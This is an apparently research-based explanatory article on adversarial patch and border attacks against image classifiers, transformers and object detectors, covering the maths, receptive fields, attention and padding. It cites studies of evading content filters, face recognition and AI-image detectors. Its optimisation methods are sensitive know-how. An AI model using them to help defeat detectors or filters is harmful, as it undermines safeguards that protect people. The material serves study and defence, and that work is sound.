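# Adversarial patches and image borders: how localised attacks work, survive a camera and escape notice

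## What are patch and border attacks, and how do they differ from small changes to every pixel?

An adversarial patch is a small region of a picture that an attacker fills with a pattern chosen to make an image-recognition model give a wrong answer. The rest of the picture is unchanged. A border attack works the same way but alters only the edge of the picture, for instance with a coloured frame a few pixels wide or a strip of faint noise along the bottom. Both produce adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a model fail. Most research on adversarial examples instead studies attacks that change every pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice.

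Faint changes to every pixel came first. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described them in 2014. In an example from MIT lecture notes, a network classifies a photograph of a pig as an airliner after someone adds noise too faint to see. Tom Brown and colleagues introduced the adversarial patch in 2017. In *Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification* (2018), Żołna, Zając and colleagues left the picture intact and put a thin border around it. They call the faint attacks "fully-affecting" and the patches "partially-affecting", and present the frame as a way to avoid both degrading the picture and covering part of it.

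The US standards agency NIST (2025) requires an adversarial example to remain similar to the original sample. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses a broader definition, in which only the attacker's intention counts. This suits patches better, since a bright sticker has little in common with the pixels it covers. NIST classes all these attacks as "evasion", which happens after the model has been trained. A backdoor trigger can look exactly like a patch, but it works only because the attacker interfered with the training.

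### From pixels to class scores

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. A 224 × 224 image, a standard input size for image classifiers, has 50,176 pixels and therefore 150,528 values. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers divide by 255, so that 0 is the darkest value and 1 the brightest.

A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of its inputs and then applies a simple fixed function, often one that replaces negative results with zero. The weights come from training on labelled pictures. The last layer produces one score for each class. A model trained on the usual version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes. The class with the highest score is the model's answer.

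Since every step is arithmetic, calculus gives the effect of a small change to any input value. The gradient of a score with respect to the image is a list of 150,528 slopes, one per value. If the slope at some red value is 0.2, raising that value by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.002. If the slope is negative, lowering the value raises the score. One backward pass through the network computes all the slopes. An attacker uses the same method as training, but adjusts the image instead of the weights.

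For a change $\delta$ with entries $\delta_i$, and slopes $g_i$, the score moves by approximately

$$\Delta s \approx \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i .$$

Under this approximation, an attacker who may change each value by at most $\varepsilon$ does best by changing every value by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its slope. Each change has a tiny effect, but all 150,528 effects add up because they are in the same direction, whereas the effects of random noise of the same strength mostly cancel out.

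In a targeted attack, the attacker raises the score of one chosen wrong class. In an untargeted attack, any wrong answer will do, so the attacker lowers the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others. Once the margin is negative, the model misclassifies the image. An attack is universal if the attacker makes the pattern once and applies it unchanged to many images.

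Computing the slopes directly requires the model's weights, and attacks that assume this access are called white-box. NIST justifies studying them on the grounds that they test a system against the worst case. Black-box attackers can at most submit pictures and see the model's output. NIST also recognises "gray-box" cases, where an attacker might know the network's design but not its weights. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) shows how far a black-box attacker can get with a simple program that tries random alterations, reads the model's scores, and keeps an alteration only if it helps. The paper defines a threat model as the attacker's goal, knowledge, and set of permitted changes. Patch, border and faint-noise attacks differ in which changes are permitted.

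### Measuring the size of a change

The usual way to limit a change is to limit its norm, a single number for its overall size. The general formula, which appears for example in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), is

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad p \ge 1 .$$

With $p = 2$ this is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares. As $p$ grows, the largest entry dominates, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value. The $\ell_0$ "norm" is the number of entries that changed, however large each change is. It is not strictly a norm, because doubling a change leaves the count the same. Some authors count whole pixels and others count separate colour values, and Croce and colleagues warn that the resulting limits are not directly comparable.

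A limit of this kind is an $\ell_p$ budget. A common $\ell_\infty$ budget for colour photographs is 8/255, which lets each red, green and blue value change by up to 8 of the 255 steps, or 3.1% of the full range. An $\ell_\infty$ budget rules out strong local changes. An $\ell_2$ budget limits the total change across the image, so an attacker can concentrate much of it in one place, and *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) notes that $\ell_2$ noise can appear to gather on the salient parts of an image.

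### Masks, patches and frames

Patch attacks use a different bookkeeping device, the mask. A mask $m$ is an array of the same height and width as the picture, with 1 at each pixel the attacker may change and 0 elsewhere. If $x$ is the original picture and $d$ holds the attacker's colours, the altered picture is

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot d ,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. Where the mask is 0 the original pixel survives, and where it is 1 the attacker's pixel takes its place. *IAP* (2025), which presents an "invisible" patch attack, uses exactly this form.

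The rows $r$ and columns $c$ run from 0 to 223. For a square patch of side $s$ with its top left corner at row $i$ and column $j$, the mask is 1 where $i \le r < i+s$ and $j \le c < j+s$. For a frame of width $W$, the mask is 1 where the smallest of $r$, $c$, $223-r$ and $223-c$ is less than $W$. The values of $d$ only have to be valid colours, between 0 and 1. *Concept-Based Masking* (2025) states the usual assumptions in full: the attacker may put the patch anywhere, the patch is much smaller than the image, and there is no limit on how much a pixel's value inside it may change.

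Some papers add noise to part of the image, while others replace that part. In *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* (2025), the altered image is $x + N\odot M$, where $M$ is the mask and $N$ is noise that the attacker builds up in fixed-size steps along the sign of the gradient. If $N$ can be as large as the colour range allows, both forms can produce the same images, because the attacker can set $N = d - x$. The difference matters when $N$ is small, because the original then shows through, or when the pattern has to be universal. A replacement patch looks the same on every photograph, while the final colours of added noise depend partly on the image beneath. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) also optimises the mask, whose values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the result can be partly transparent. The method penalises large masks but does not fix their area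 in advance.

An attacker can write a frame over the picture's outermost pixels, which are then lost, or add it around the picture. Adding a frame $W$ pixels wide around the picture keeps every original pixel but enlarges the input from 224 to $224 + 2W$ pixels on each side. Many modern networks accept the larger input. If a network does not, the attacker must shrink the picture to make room for the frame.

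### How much of the picture, and how much influence

A 50 × 50 patch on a 224 × 224 image covers 2,500 pixels, or 5.0%. Its corner can sit at any of 175 rows and 175 columns, so it has 30,625 possible positions, while a frame has only one. A frame $W$ pixels wide that replaces the image's outer pixels covers $4W(224-W)$ pixels, so even a 10-pixel frame covers 17.1% of the image.

| Region the attacker controls | Pixels | Share of image | Estimated influence (8/255 on every value = 1) |
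|---|---|---|---|
| 50 × 50 patch | 2,500 | 5.0% | 0.79 |
| Frame, width 1 | 892 | 1.8% | 0.28 |
| Frame, width 4 | 3,520 | 7.0% | 1.12 |
| Frame, width 10 | 8,560 | 17.1% | 2.72 |
| Frame, width 20 | 16,320 | 32.5% | 5.18 |

A frame of width 20 covers nearly a third of the image, more than six times the area of the patch. (For a frame of width 2, the formula gives 1,776 pixels. *Sparse-RS* gives 1,176, which appears to be an error, since its figure of 2,652 for width 3 agrees with the formula.) Adding the frame outside the image changes the shares only slightly. At width 4, it makes up 6.8% of the enlarged picture.

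The last column comes from a deliberately crude calculation. Suppose that all the slopes have the same size $g$, that the original values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the image has $n$ values in all. Faint noise moves each value by $\varepsilon$ in the useful direction and changes the score by $gn\varepsilon$, if one ignores the few values too close to 0 or 1 to move that far. A patch that covers a share $a$ of the image reaches only $an$ values, but it can send each of them all the way to 0 or to 1, whichever helps. A value that starts at $v$ can fall by $v$ or rise by $1-v$, and both distances average one half. The patch therefore changes the score by $gan/2$. Setting the two equal gives

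$$a = 2\varepsilon .$$

For $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the break-even share is 6.3% of the image, about the area of a 56 × 56 square. A 50 × 50 patch covers slightly less than this, and a frame of width 4 covers more.

This is only a guide to orders of magnitude. Real slopes are very unequal, so an attacker who can choose among 30,625 positions will look for steep ones, while a frame is confined to the edge. The slopes also hold only close to the original image. Croce and colleagues note that their own linear analysis has this limit, since most modern networks are piecewise linear and the analysis therefore applies approximately within a small enough neighbourhood of the input. Changing a value from 0 to 1 goes beyond that neighbourhood, so an attacker with gradient access has to keep recomputing the slopes as the pattern changes. A universal pattern is at a further disadvantage, because the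 useful direction differs between photographs and the pattern cannot be adjusted for each one.

Experiments show how loose this estimate is. Croce and colleagues let their program change only 50 scattered pixels, 0.1% of the image, with at most 10,000 queries per image. By the calculation above, those pixels have one sixty-third of the influence of 8/255 noise. Yet against two widely used network designs, VGG and ResNet, the attack succeeded on 97.6% and 94.6% respectively of the images they had classified correctly. This must be partly because 8/255 noise is far stronger than needed to fool an undefended model. The search also finds pixels with much more influence than average.

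Whether the noise or the patch is the larger change depends on the norm. Under the same assumptions about pixel values, full-strength 8/255 noise alters all 50,176 pixels and has an $\ell_2$ length of about 12. The 50 × 50 patch alters only 2,500 pixels, but its $\ell_2$ length is about 50, and individual changes within it are up to 32 times the $\ell_\infty$ budget.

### Two limits that overlap, and how to combine them

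An $\ell_\infty$ budget and a patch limit each define a set of permitted images, and neither set contains the other. Faint noise over the whole picture satisfies the $\ell_\infty$ budget but breaks the patch limit, because it changes pixels outside any one square. A patch that turns a black pixel white satisfies the patch limit but exceeds the budget. Only images with a faint change inside a single square satisfy both. A model that resists one kind of attack, for instance after $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training, is therefore not guaranteed to resist the other.

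Raising the budget $\varepsilon$ until it includes patches does not help. Allowing a pixel to change from black to white requires $\varepsilon = 1$, which permits every possible image, including ordinary photographs of other things. No classifier could or should give the same answer to all of them. The patch set avoids this problem because each image in it differs from the original only within a small region, where pixels can take any value. The set is also not convex. If one image has a patch in the top left corner and another has one in the bottom right, their average has a half-strength patch in each corner and so lies outside the set.

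Proving that a model is safe against patches is laborious, because the obvious method has to check each position separately. Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, divide the pixels into non-overlapping groups and let the attacker alter at most $k$ groups, each by a change of $\ell_2$ length at most $\varepsilon$. They then enclose this set of changes in a larger, smoother one, which requires only that the lengths over all groups add up to at most $k\varepsilon$. A proof for the larger set also covers the original, but the proof may fail even when the model is safe. Unlike an ordinary patch attack, this version limits the strength of the change as well as its extent. Its groups are also fixed, whereas an ordinary patch can be placed freely, so on a grid of square tiles a patch the size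 of one tile can touch four at once.

Limits on extent and on strength combine easily. The rule

$$|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon\, m_i \quad\text{for every value } i$$

gives the ordinary $\ell_\infty$ budget if the mask is 1 everywhere, and a full-strength patch if the mask marks a square and $\varepsilon$ is 1. Everything in between is available too, including a faint change in one strip of the picture.

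Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, tested that last case on detectors that tell AI-generated pictures from real photographs. The attacker could alter only a horizontal band at the top or bottom of the image, where a meme's caption would go. The band covered 22% of the image height, and the attacker could change each pixel value in it by at most 16/255. In the equal-slopes calculation, this has the same influence as changing every pixel value in the image by 3.5/255, less than half of the usual budget. The attacker also optimised the noise to survive resizing, compression and screenshots.

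The attack worked, but the paper reports two very different results for a detector built on the image model CLIP, with noise in the bottom band made separately for each picture. In the main results, AUC (the chance that the detector rates a random synthetic picture as more suspicious than a random real one) falls from 0.996 to 0.705, and 78% of synthetic pictures pass as real. In a statistical check on the same detector and band, AUC falls from 0.997 to 0.938, and 36% pass as real. The milder figures seem more reliable. If half the test pictures are synthetic, as in the data the paper describes, a detector that misses 78% of them can be right at most 61% of the time, yet the main results list an accuracy of 88.5%. The milder figures come with an accuracy of 82%, which is consistent with missing 36%.

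Attacks with a limited $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the sizes of all the changes, tend to concentrate on a few values. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) kept the $\ell_1$ budget fixed and added a cap on the change to any single value. Across 18 combinations of attack, ordinarily trained model and dataset, caps of 32/255 or tighter preserved a median of 97% of the original success, while the largest change in the image shrank by a median of 80%. This shows that the attacks mostly didn't need strong local changes. The cap has to apply while the attack searches, because clipping a finished perturbation reduced success by up to 88 percentage points more than letting the attack redistribute its change under the cap. Results were more mixed for models with adversarial training.

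### Do small norms describe real attackers?

Gilmer and colleagues argue that real attackers rarely have to keep their changes small. They found that well over fifty papers on defences use the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random image from the dataset and may change it within a small $\ell_p$ budget. Many of those papers cite security as their motive. Gilmer and colleagues asked what real attackers have to achieve, and sorted the possible constraints by how much they limit the attacker.

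| What the attacker must supply | Example |
|---|---|
| An altered version of a given image that nobody can tell from the original | None found |
| An altered version that keeps the content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Any input that looks genuine to a person | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past face recognition while guards watch |
| Any input that carries a certain payload | Spam or malware |
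| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Only the first row requires changes nobody can see, and they found no convincing case for that row. Attackers may well prefer to be subtle, but they can use something cruder if subtlety fails.

They add that $\ell_p$ distance is a poor measure of visibility. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is very hard to notice, yet for most images it is a large change in every $\ell_p$ norm. Of two images at the same $\ell_2$ distance from an original, one can look almost untouched and the other plainly spoiled. The strongest defence of the time for handwritten digits withstood changes of up to 0.3 in $\ell_\infty$. In one test, an attack that ignored this limit but altered only the background around the digit fooled the defended model every time, although the digit stayed perfectly legible.

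Patches and frames fit the second row of the table fairly well. Żołna and colleagues describe an attacker who wants to upload forbidden video past a site's filter without distracting viewers or losing any of the content. This is nearly the boxing example, and Gilmer and colleagues mention a larger background among the changes that such viewers would put up with. Nakagawa and colleagues add a practical reason to use patches for attacks through a camera. An attacker can stick a patch to a wall, but adding noise to the whole image would mean altering everything in the camera's view or breaking into the system behind it.

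The critique also applies to patches. Its best-known example is a stop sign that an attacker alters to confuse self-driving cars. Stickers on the sign are easy to notice, and they take more skill than covering the sign with a bag or knocking it down, either of which would work whatever model the car uses. A patch attack is a realistic threat only if the attacker needs the object to stay in place and look more or less normal.

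The case for $\ell_p$ budgets is that they are useful for measurement. They let different laboratories compare attacks and models on equal terms, as Shirian and colleagues observe. They also remove the need for a person to check the correct label, because every image within a small enough distance of a picture of a cat still shows a cat. Patch limits do not guarantee this, since a 50 × 50 patch can completely cover a small bird. According to Gilmer and colleagues, $\ell_p$ robustness began as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate and whose solution might carry over to harder ones. Ian Goodfellow, who helped to set that problem, is also a co-author of their critique, where he adds a note defending small-norm research as basic science. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that robustness measures an aspect of progress in machine learning that accuracy misses, whether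 or not an attacker exists, because small perturbations can reduce a model that outperforms people on ordinary pictures to random guessing.

Gilmer and colleagues report that by 2018 the best defences against small perturbations amounted to training directly on the $\ell_p$ measure, and that these did not seem to help against other kinds of attack, as researchers had hoped they would. Defences also proved harder to evaluate than expected, and later work showed that 18 published ones were weaker than reported. *Position* (2025), an essay on adversarial research into large language models, still describes progress on small perturbations as slow. But it also criticises the newer problems as less clearly defined, which is a reason to keep at least one test with exact rules. A result under an 8/255 budget gives some information about how steeply a model's scores change around ordinary pictures,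 but it is weak evidence about what a sticker or a frame would do.

### Transfer, invisibility and the "Boundary Attack"

Writers on patches often call them "transferable", which can mean two unrelated things. Physical transfer means that the attack still works after someone prints the pattern, places it in a scene and photographs it. Cross-model transfer means that the attack works against a model that the attacker did not use to make the pattern. Either can occur without the other. For example, a printed patch may work against one network in every light and from every angle but have no effect on another network.

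Both also differ from success on new images, which is the aim of a universal attack. Croce and colleagues tested success on new images together with transfer to another network. They used gradients from one network to make universal patches of 50 × 50 pixels, each aimed at a chosen class, and pasted them digitally onto photographs not used to make them. Against the network used to make the patches, the better of their two methods succeeded 99.6% of the time on VGG and 94.9% on ResNet. Against the other network, the rate fell to 0.0% for patches made on VGG and 3.3% for those made on ResNet. Their universal frames succeeded more than 99% of the time on the network used to make them and never on the other. The survey *From Vulnerability to Robustness* (2025) uses "transferability" for generalisation "across multiple inputs and sometimes across different models", but these results are a reason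 to separate the two.

"Invisible" can mean different things. A change is imperceptible if a person who compares the altered image with the original does not notice it. This is the goal in both *IAP* and the paper on localised noise. Gilmer and colleagues point out that noticing a change also depends on the viewer, including how long they look and how much they want to find a difference. A change is inconspicuous if people can see it but have no reason to suspect it. The survey mentions patches that pass for stickers, logos or graffiti. The viewer has no original to compare these with, so the size of the change in any norm does not matter.

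The third sense concerns what a model detects, not what people see. Object detectors are models that draw a box around each thing they find in a picture, and a "vanishing" attack makes such a model miss an object. A person carrying a garish printed pattern can be invisible to the detector even though everyone else in the street can easily see them. "Detector" can also mean a program that looks for signs of an attack, or one that spots AI-generated images, as in the work of Budhkar and colleagues.

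The Boundary Attack, which Wieland Brendel, Jonas Rauber and Matthias Bethge published in 2018, is named after the decision boundary, not the border of the image. The decision boundary is the surface in the space of all possible images where a model's answer switches from one class to another. The attack starts from an image that the model already gets wrong and moves along that surface towards the original picture while keeping the answer wrong. It requires only the model's final label and may alter any pixel in the image.

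## Why can a change away from the main object alter the model's answer?

A patch in a corner or a frame around the edge can alter the model's answer without changing any pixel of the main object. An ordinary classifier converts the whole picture into one list of class scores without first isolating the object, so background pixels affect the scores too. Convolutional networks and vision transformers, the two main designs, compute these scores in different ways.

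### Convolutional networks: local filters, then an average

A convolutional network slides small filters, often 3 × 3, across the picture. At each position, a filter computes a weighted sum of the values beneath it. These sums form a new grid, which the next layer filters. Some layers move in steps of two, which halves the grid's width and height. Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Pad*, count five such layers in ImageNet classifiers of the ResNet family. In ResNet-50, a common network with 50 layers, a width of 224 pixels therefore shrinks to 112, 56, 28, 14 and then 7. The last grid has 49 cells, spaced about 32 input pixels apart, and each cell holds 2,048 numbers, called features.

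The receptive field of a cell is the part of the picture that can affect it. Suppose layer $l$ has filters of width $k_l$ and reads a grid whose neighbouring values lie $j_l$ input pixels apart. The receptive field then has width

$$R = 1 + \sum_l (k_l - 1)\,j_l .$$

A 3 × 3 filter widens the area of the picture that can influence a cell by only 2 pixels at full resolution, but by 64 pixels on the final 7 × 7 grid. In the PyTorch version of ResNet-50, this area ends up 427 pixels wide, nearly twice the width of the picture. Almost every pixel can therefore influence every final cell, although pixels near a cell's centre have far more paths to it than distant ones.

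ResNet-50 then averages the 49 cells. If $h_k$ holds the features of cell $k$, and $w_c$ and $b_c$ are the learned weights and constant for class $c$, the score is

$$s_c = b_c + \frac{1}{49}\sum_{k=1}^{49} w_c\cdot h_k .$$

A corner cell counts as much as the central one. Features have no fixed upper limit, so a few extreme cells can outweigh many ordinary ones. Suppose each of 49 cells favours "cat" over "toaster" by 5 points. An attacker who controls 4 cells must make each of them favour "toaster" by more than 56 points to outweigh the other 45. An attacker who controls 24 cells needs only a little over 5 points in each.

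### Vision transformers: attention between tokens

A vision transformer cuts a 224 × 224 picture into a 14 × 14 grid of squares, each 16 pixels wide, and turns each square into a list of numbers called a token. It adds one "class token", and computes the class scores from that token's final values. In every layer the tokens exchange information through a step known as attention. The network derives a query, a key and a value from each token. The match between token $i$'s query and token $j$'s key gives a number $Z_{ij}$, and the weight of token $j$ in the update of token $i$ is

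$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{Z_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{Z_{im}}} .$$

The update is the sum of all values, each multiplied by its weight. If all matches are equal, each of the 197 tokens has a weight of 0.5%. If one token's match is 7.5 higher than the rest, its weight rises to 90%. A corner token can therefore dominate the class token's update in a single step, however far it is from the object.

Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, designed patches to do this. They found that queries can form one cluster and keys another. A patch that moves its own key into the query cluster becomes the best match for most tokens. Ordinary gradient attacks tend not to find such patches, because the exponential formula is nearly flat when one weight is close to 1 or 0. In the transformers they measured, the gradient through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than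 the gradient through the values. They therefore made the attack raise the matches $Z_{ij}$ directly. Patches covering 0.5% of the picture, about the area of one token, reduced a vision transformer's accuracy to as low as 0%.

### How many cells and tokens does a border touch?

A thin frame touches every cell and every token along the edge. If each cell in the 7 × 7 grid is assigned its own 32 × 32 square of the picture, the frame touches $4\times(7-1)=24$ cells. On the 14 × 14 grid, it touches $4\times(14-1)=52$ tokens. A compact patch overlaps far fewer, and the exact number depends on how the patch lines up with the grid.

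| Region, on a 224 × 224 picture | Final cells of ResNet-50 (of 49) | Tokens (of 196) |
|---|---|---|
| Frame, 1 to 16 pixels wide | 24 | 52 |
| 50 × 50 patch | 4 to 9 | 16 to 25 |

The frame here replaces the outermost pixels of the picture. If a 4-pixel-wide frame is added around the picture instead, the input grows to 232 × 232 pixels and ResNet-50's final grid grows to 8 × 8. The frame then touches 28 of the grid's 64 cells.

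These counts offer a plausible explanation for the reach of borders, but they do not prove it, because a change can touch a token without controlling it. A frame one pixel wide alters only 16 of the 256 pixels in most edge tokens, while a 50 × 50 patch completely covers between four and nine tokens. In a convolutional network, the counts also separate patch from frame less clearly, because the receptive fields are so large that either can have some influence on almost every cell.

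Convolutional networks also use edge pixels less than interior ones. Alsallakh and colleagues counted the paths from each input pixel to the output. A single 3 × 3 filter uses an interior pixel nine times but a corner pixel only four times, even with a ring of zeros added around the grid, and the difference compounds from layer to layer. Consistent with this, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) attacked one 16 × 16 square at a time in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* and found that a ResNet was most vulnerable at the centre, even in photographs whose main object was in a corner. A transformer called DeiT was about equally vulnerable everywhere. Borders therefore seem to give an attacker many places to attack, but in a convolutional network each one is relatively weak.

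*Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Deep Neural Networks from Image Boundary* (Alrasheedi and Zhong, 2023) compares a 50 × 50 patch in the top left corner with a frame 5 pixels wide around the edge, using the same models and allowing each attack 50 steps per picture. The frame did better on five of six convolutional networks and tied on the sixth. It succeeded 99.7% of the time on ResNet-50, against 88% for the patch, and 95% of the time on ResNet-101, against 64%. But on a 224 × 224 picture the frame covers about 1.75 times the area of the patch, so its advantage may come from area alone. A frame 3 pixels wide would have been a fairer comparison because its area is closer to the patch's.

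### LaVAN: a small patch beside the object

*LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) gave the clearest early demonstration that an attacker can change a model's answer without covering the main object. They attacked Inception v3, a convolutional network that takes 299 × 299 pixel pictures. Their patch measured 42 × 42 pixels, or 2% of the picture, and they placed it near a corner to keep it off the main object. At each step, the attack raised the score of a chosen target class and lowered the score of whichever class was leading.

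The experiments used two kinds of noise. "Image-domain" noise stays within the valid colour range, while "network-domain" noise can take any value, which the paper compares to shining a very bright torch into someone's eye. No image file or printed sticker can contain values outside the valid range, so network-domain results show how the network behaves but overstate what a real attacker could do.

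Karmon and colleagues made each of their first patches for a single picture, target and position, using up to 10,000 optimisation steps. They later made universal patches, one for each of 14 target classes. While making each one, they placed it at random positions on pictures drawn from a set of 100. They then tested it in the bottom right corner of 100 new pictures.

| Version | Target class with at least 90% confidence | Target class ranked first | Original class no longer first |
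|---|---|---|---|
| Single picture, network-domain | 79% | 91% | 98% |
| Universal, network-domain | 43% | 89% | 100% |
| Universal, image-domain | 28.3% | 74.1% | 78.9% |

(The paper is inconsistent about the first figure, which it gives as 79% of 110 cases and elsewhere as 75 out of 100.)

The single-picture patches were fragile. When Karmon and colleagues moved one by a single pixel in any direction, the network returned to its original answer with high confidence. The patch also failed on another picture unless they moved a margin of the original picture with it. The pattern evidently worked in combination with the pixels around it. The universal patches did not have this weakness. In a test that slid network-domain patches across whole pictures, the target class reached 90% confidence at 83% of positions on average. Some of those positions must have covered the object, so this figure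 measures tolerance to movement more than the effect of changing the background.

Gu and colleagues saw a similar effect in transformers, but it depended on how the shifted patch lined up with the model's tokens. A patch they made for one position on the small transformer DeiT-tiny fooled the model only about 2% of the time after a one-pixel shift, but 28% to 29% of the time after a 16-pixel shift, which lined the patch up with the next token. On the comparable ResNet18, the success rate was no more than 0.5% after either shift.

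LaVAN's success also depended on the classes involved. With image-domain patches on pictures of bananas, the target "baseball" received an average score of 0.98 and "volcano" only 0.06. Pictures of hatchets resisted almost every target except "baseball". Karmon and colleagues suggest that a small patch can imitate a class with a distinctive local texture more easily than one that depends on overall shape. The individual scores are rough because the 100 test pictures included few examples of each original class. They do show that the main object still has some influence, since some objects are harder for a patch to outweigh than others.

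### Is the patch simply the most salient thing in the picture?

Brown, Mané and colleagues proposed an explanation in *Adversarial Patch* (2017). A photograph may contain several things, but its training label names only one, so a network has to learn which is the most salient. A patch could exploit this by producing much stronger evidence for its class than any real object does. They did not test this belief directly, but one of their results supports it: a picture of an ordinary toaster, pasted in at the same size, was much less effective than a patch optimised for "toaster". LaVAN's patches also contain features of their target class, such as fur or eyes.

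Karmon and colleagues disagreed, based on gradients. They took attacked pictures and adjusted all the pixels step by step, either towards the original class or away from the target class, and recorded where the adjustments were largest. In one example, a sports car that the network had classified as an iPod, the largest adjustments were almost entirely outside the patch. Across 1,400 combinations of picture and target for each type of noise, they found the 42 × 42 region with the most activity and checked whether it overlapped the patch. When they measured activity by the largest single adjustment, the region overlapped the patch in 0.4% to 0.7% of cases. When they used the sum of the adjustments, it overlapped in about 0.1% of cases for network-domain noise and just over 5% for image-domain noise.

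A 42 × 42 region placed at random in a 299 × 299 picture would overlap a patch in the corner 2.7% of the time. Most of these rates are well below this baseline, but the summed rate for image-domain patches is about twice as high. Gradients tend to concentrate on the object, so a corner would score low even without a patch.

The gradient test also measures the effect of a small further change to the attacked picture, not what caused the new answer. The patch certainly caused it, because it is the only difference between the original picture and the attacked one. If a feature has levelled off, a slight change to the patch may do nothing, even though removing the patch would restore the original answer. Because ResNet-50 averages its final cells, each contributes $w_c\cdot h_k/49$ to the score. This may be enormous for a cell under the patch, but the gradient with respect to a cell's features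 is $w_c/49$ for every cell. A patch can therefore supply most of the evidence for a class without standing out in a gradient map, so both sides' measurements can be correct.

The effect also depends on the network's design. Gu and colleagues repeated the measurement with a patch of 16 × 16 pixels, 0.51% of the picture. On ResNet50, the patch accounted for 0.42% of the total gradient towards the true class, slightly less than its share of the area. On DeiT-small, a transformer of similar size, it accounted for 1.98%, nearly four times its share. The patch contained the largest gradient in 8.3% of cases on DeiT-small and 0.17% on ResNet50.

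Brown and colleagues also predicted that an object detector shown a toaster patch would report a toaster and still find the other objects, because a detector does not have to choose one label. Lovisotto and colleagues later used patches to attack DETR, a transformer-based detector, and reduced its mean average precision, a standard accuracy score, to less than 3%. One patch stopped DETR from finding the remaining objects. This shows that competition for a single label cannot be the only way in which patches work. It does not quite refute the prediction, because Lovisotto and colleagues optimised their patches to disrupt detection, while Brown and colleagues had in mind a patch that imitates a toaster.

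### What can heat maps settle?

Grad-CAM is a widely used method for showing which regions of a picture support a given class. For each feature in the final grid of a convolutional network, it averages the gradient of the class score over all cells to get a weight. It then takes the weighted sum of the features in each cell and sets negative results to zero. In a network that ends like ResNet-50, the weights are $w_c/49$, so the map shows exactly how much each cell adds to the score, except that cells that lower the score appear as zero. This map is closer than a pixel gradient to what Brown and colleagues meant by salience.

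Żołna and colleagues found that heat maps often shift to the edge of a picture when it has an adversarial frame. Alrasheedi and Zhong show three pictures under patch and frame attacks. In two of them, the heat map highlighted the patch or the frame. In the third, it highlighted neither, although both attacks succeeded.

The third case can occur because each final cell has a receptive field wider than the picture, so pixels at the edge can change a cell in the middle. Grad-CAM locates the cells whose features support the answer, but it cannot trace those features back to the pixels that produced them. Its map for ResNet-50 has only 49 values, which software enlarges into a smooth image, so the map cannot separate a frame 3 pixels wide from the 29 pixels of picture next to it in the same cell. Grad-CAM also omits evidence against a class, and an untargeted attack might succeed mainly by suppressing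 the correct class. A more direct test would copy the features of selected cells from the clean picture into the attacked one and check whether the original answer returns.

### Padding and the special role of edges

Convolutional networks also process the borders of an image differently from its interior. A filter centred on a border cell extends past the grid, and most networks fill the gap with zeros in every layer, which is called zero padding. Because these zeros are the same for every picture, the network can use them as a fixed reference point to work out position.

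A network that applies the same filters everywhere and then averages can still detect position, though in theory it should not. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Kayhan and van Gemert, 2020) showed this with a network that had one 5 × 5 filter followed by a global maximum. The network learned to tell perfectly whether a small picture was in the top left or the bottom right of a larger one. A filter can do this by shifting its output to one side, so that the output falls off the grid at one edge and stays on it at the other. A larger network, ResNet-18, could still solve the task with a black border of 128 pixels on every side. This suggests that edge effects can reach every part of a 224 × 224 picture, where no pixel is more than 112 from an edge.

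Networks trained for ordinary classification also contain position information. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, froze two trained networks and fitted a small extra layer to predict each pixel's horizontal position from their features. The correlation with the true position was 0.93 for ResNet-152 and 0.74 for VGG16, but only 0.01 when the extra layer used the raw picture instead. Removing the padding from VGG16 cut the correlation to 0.38, though this may partly be because the network had learned its weights with padding. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, avoided that problem by training a small network from scratch with each kind of padding. Zero padding gave a correlation of 0.41, and padding that mirrors the picture gave 0.21, about the same as no padding. *Global Pooling,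 More than Meets the Eye* (2021) adds that different features encode different positions, which would explain how the information can survive the final average.

Some filters specialise in responding to the padded edge. Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023), in *Padding Aware Neurons*, found 81 of them in ResNet-50, or 2% of the filters they examined. In the examples they illustrate, this response disappeared when they replaced the zeros in the padding with a mirror image of the picture. Padding can also cause errors without any attacker. Alsallakh and colleagues describe a traffic-light detector that gave a clearly visible light a score of 7% when it fell within a certain horizontal band, and a high score when they shifted the scene up or down.

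None of these experiments tested whether border attacks work by disturbing these edge signals. An adversarial frame changes the pixels next to the padding but leaves the zeros unchanged. Such attacks don't need padding, because frames also work on vision transformers, which cut the picture into exact squares without padding and learn a separate code for each position. In Alrasheedi and Zhong's comparison, the 5-pixel frame succeeded on 99% of pictures against a transformer trained on the same ten classes as the convolutional networks. Testing frames on two networks that differ only in their padding, one with zeros and one with mirrored edges, would show whether padding contributes.

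### Borders that give a frozen model a new task

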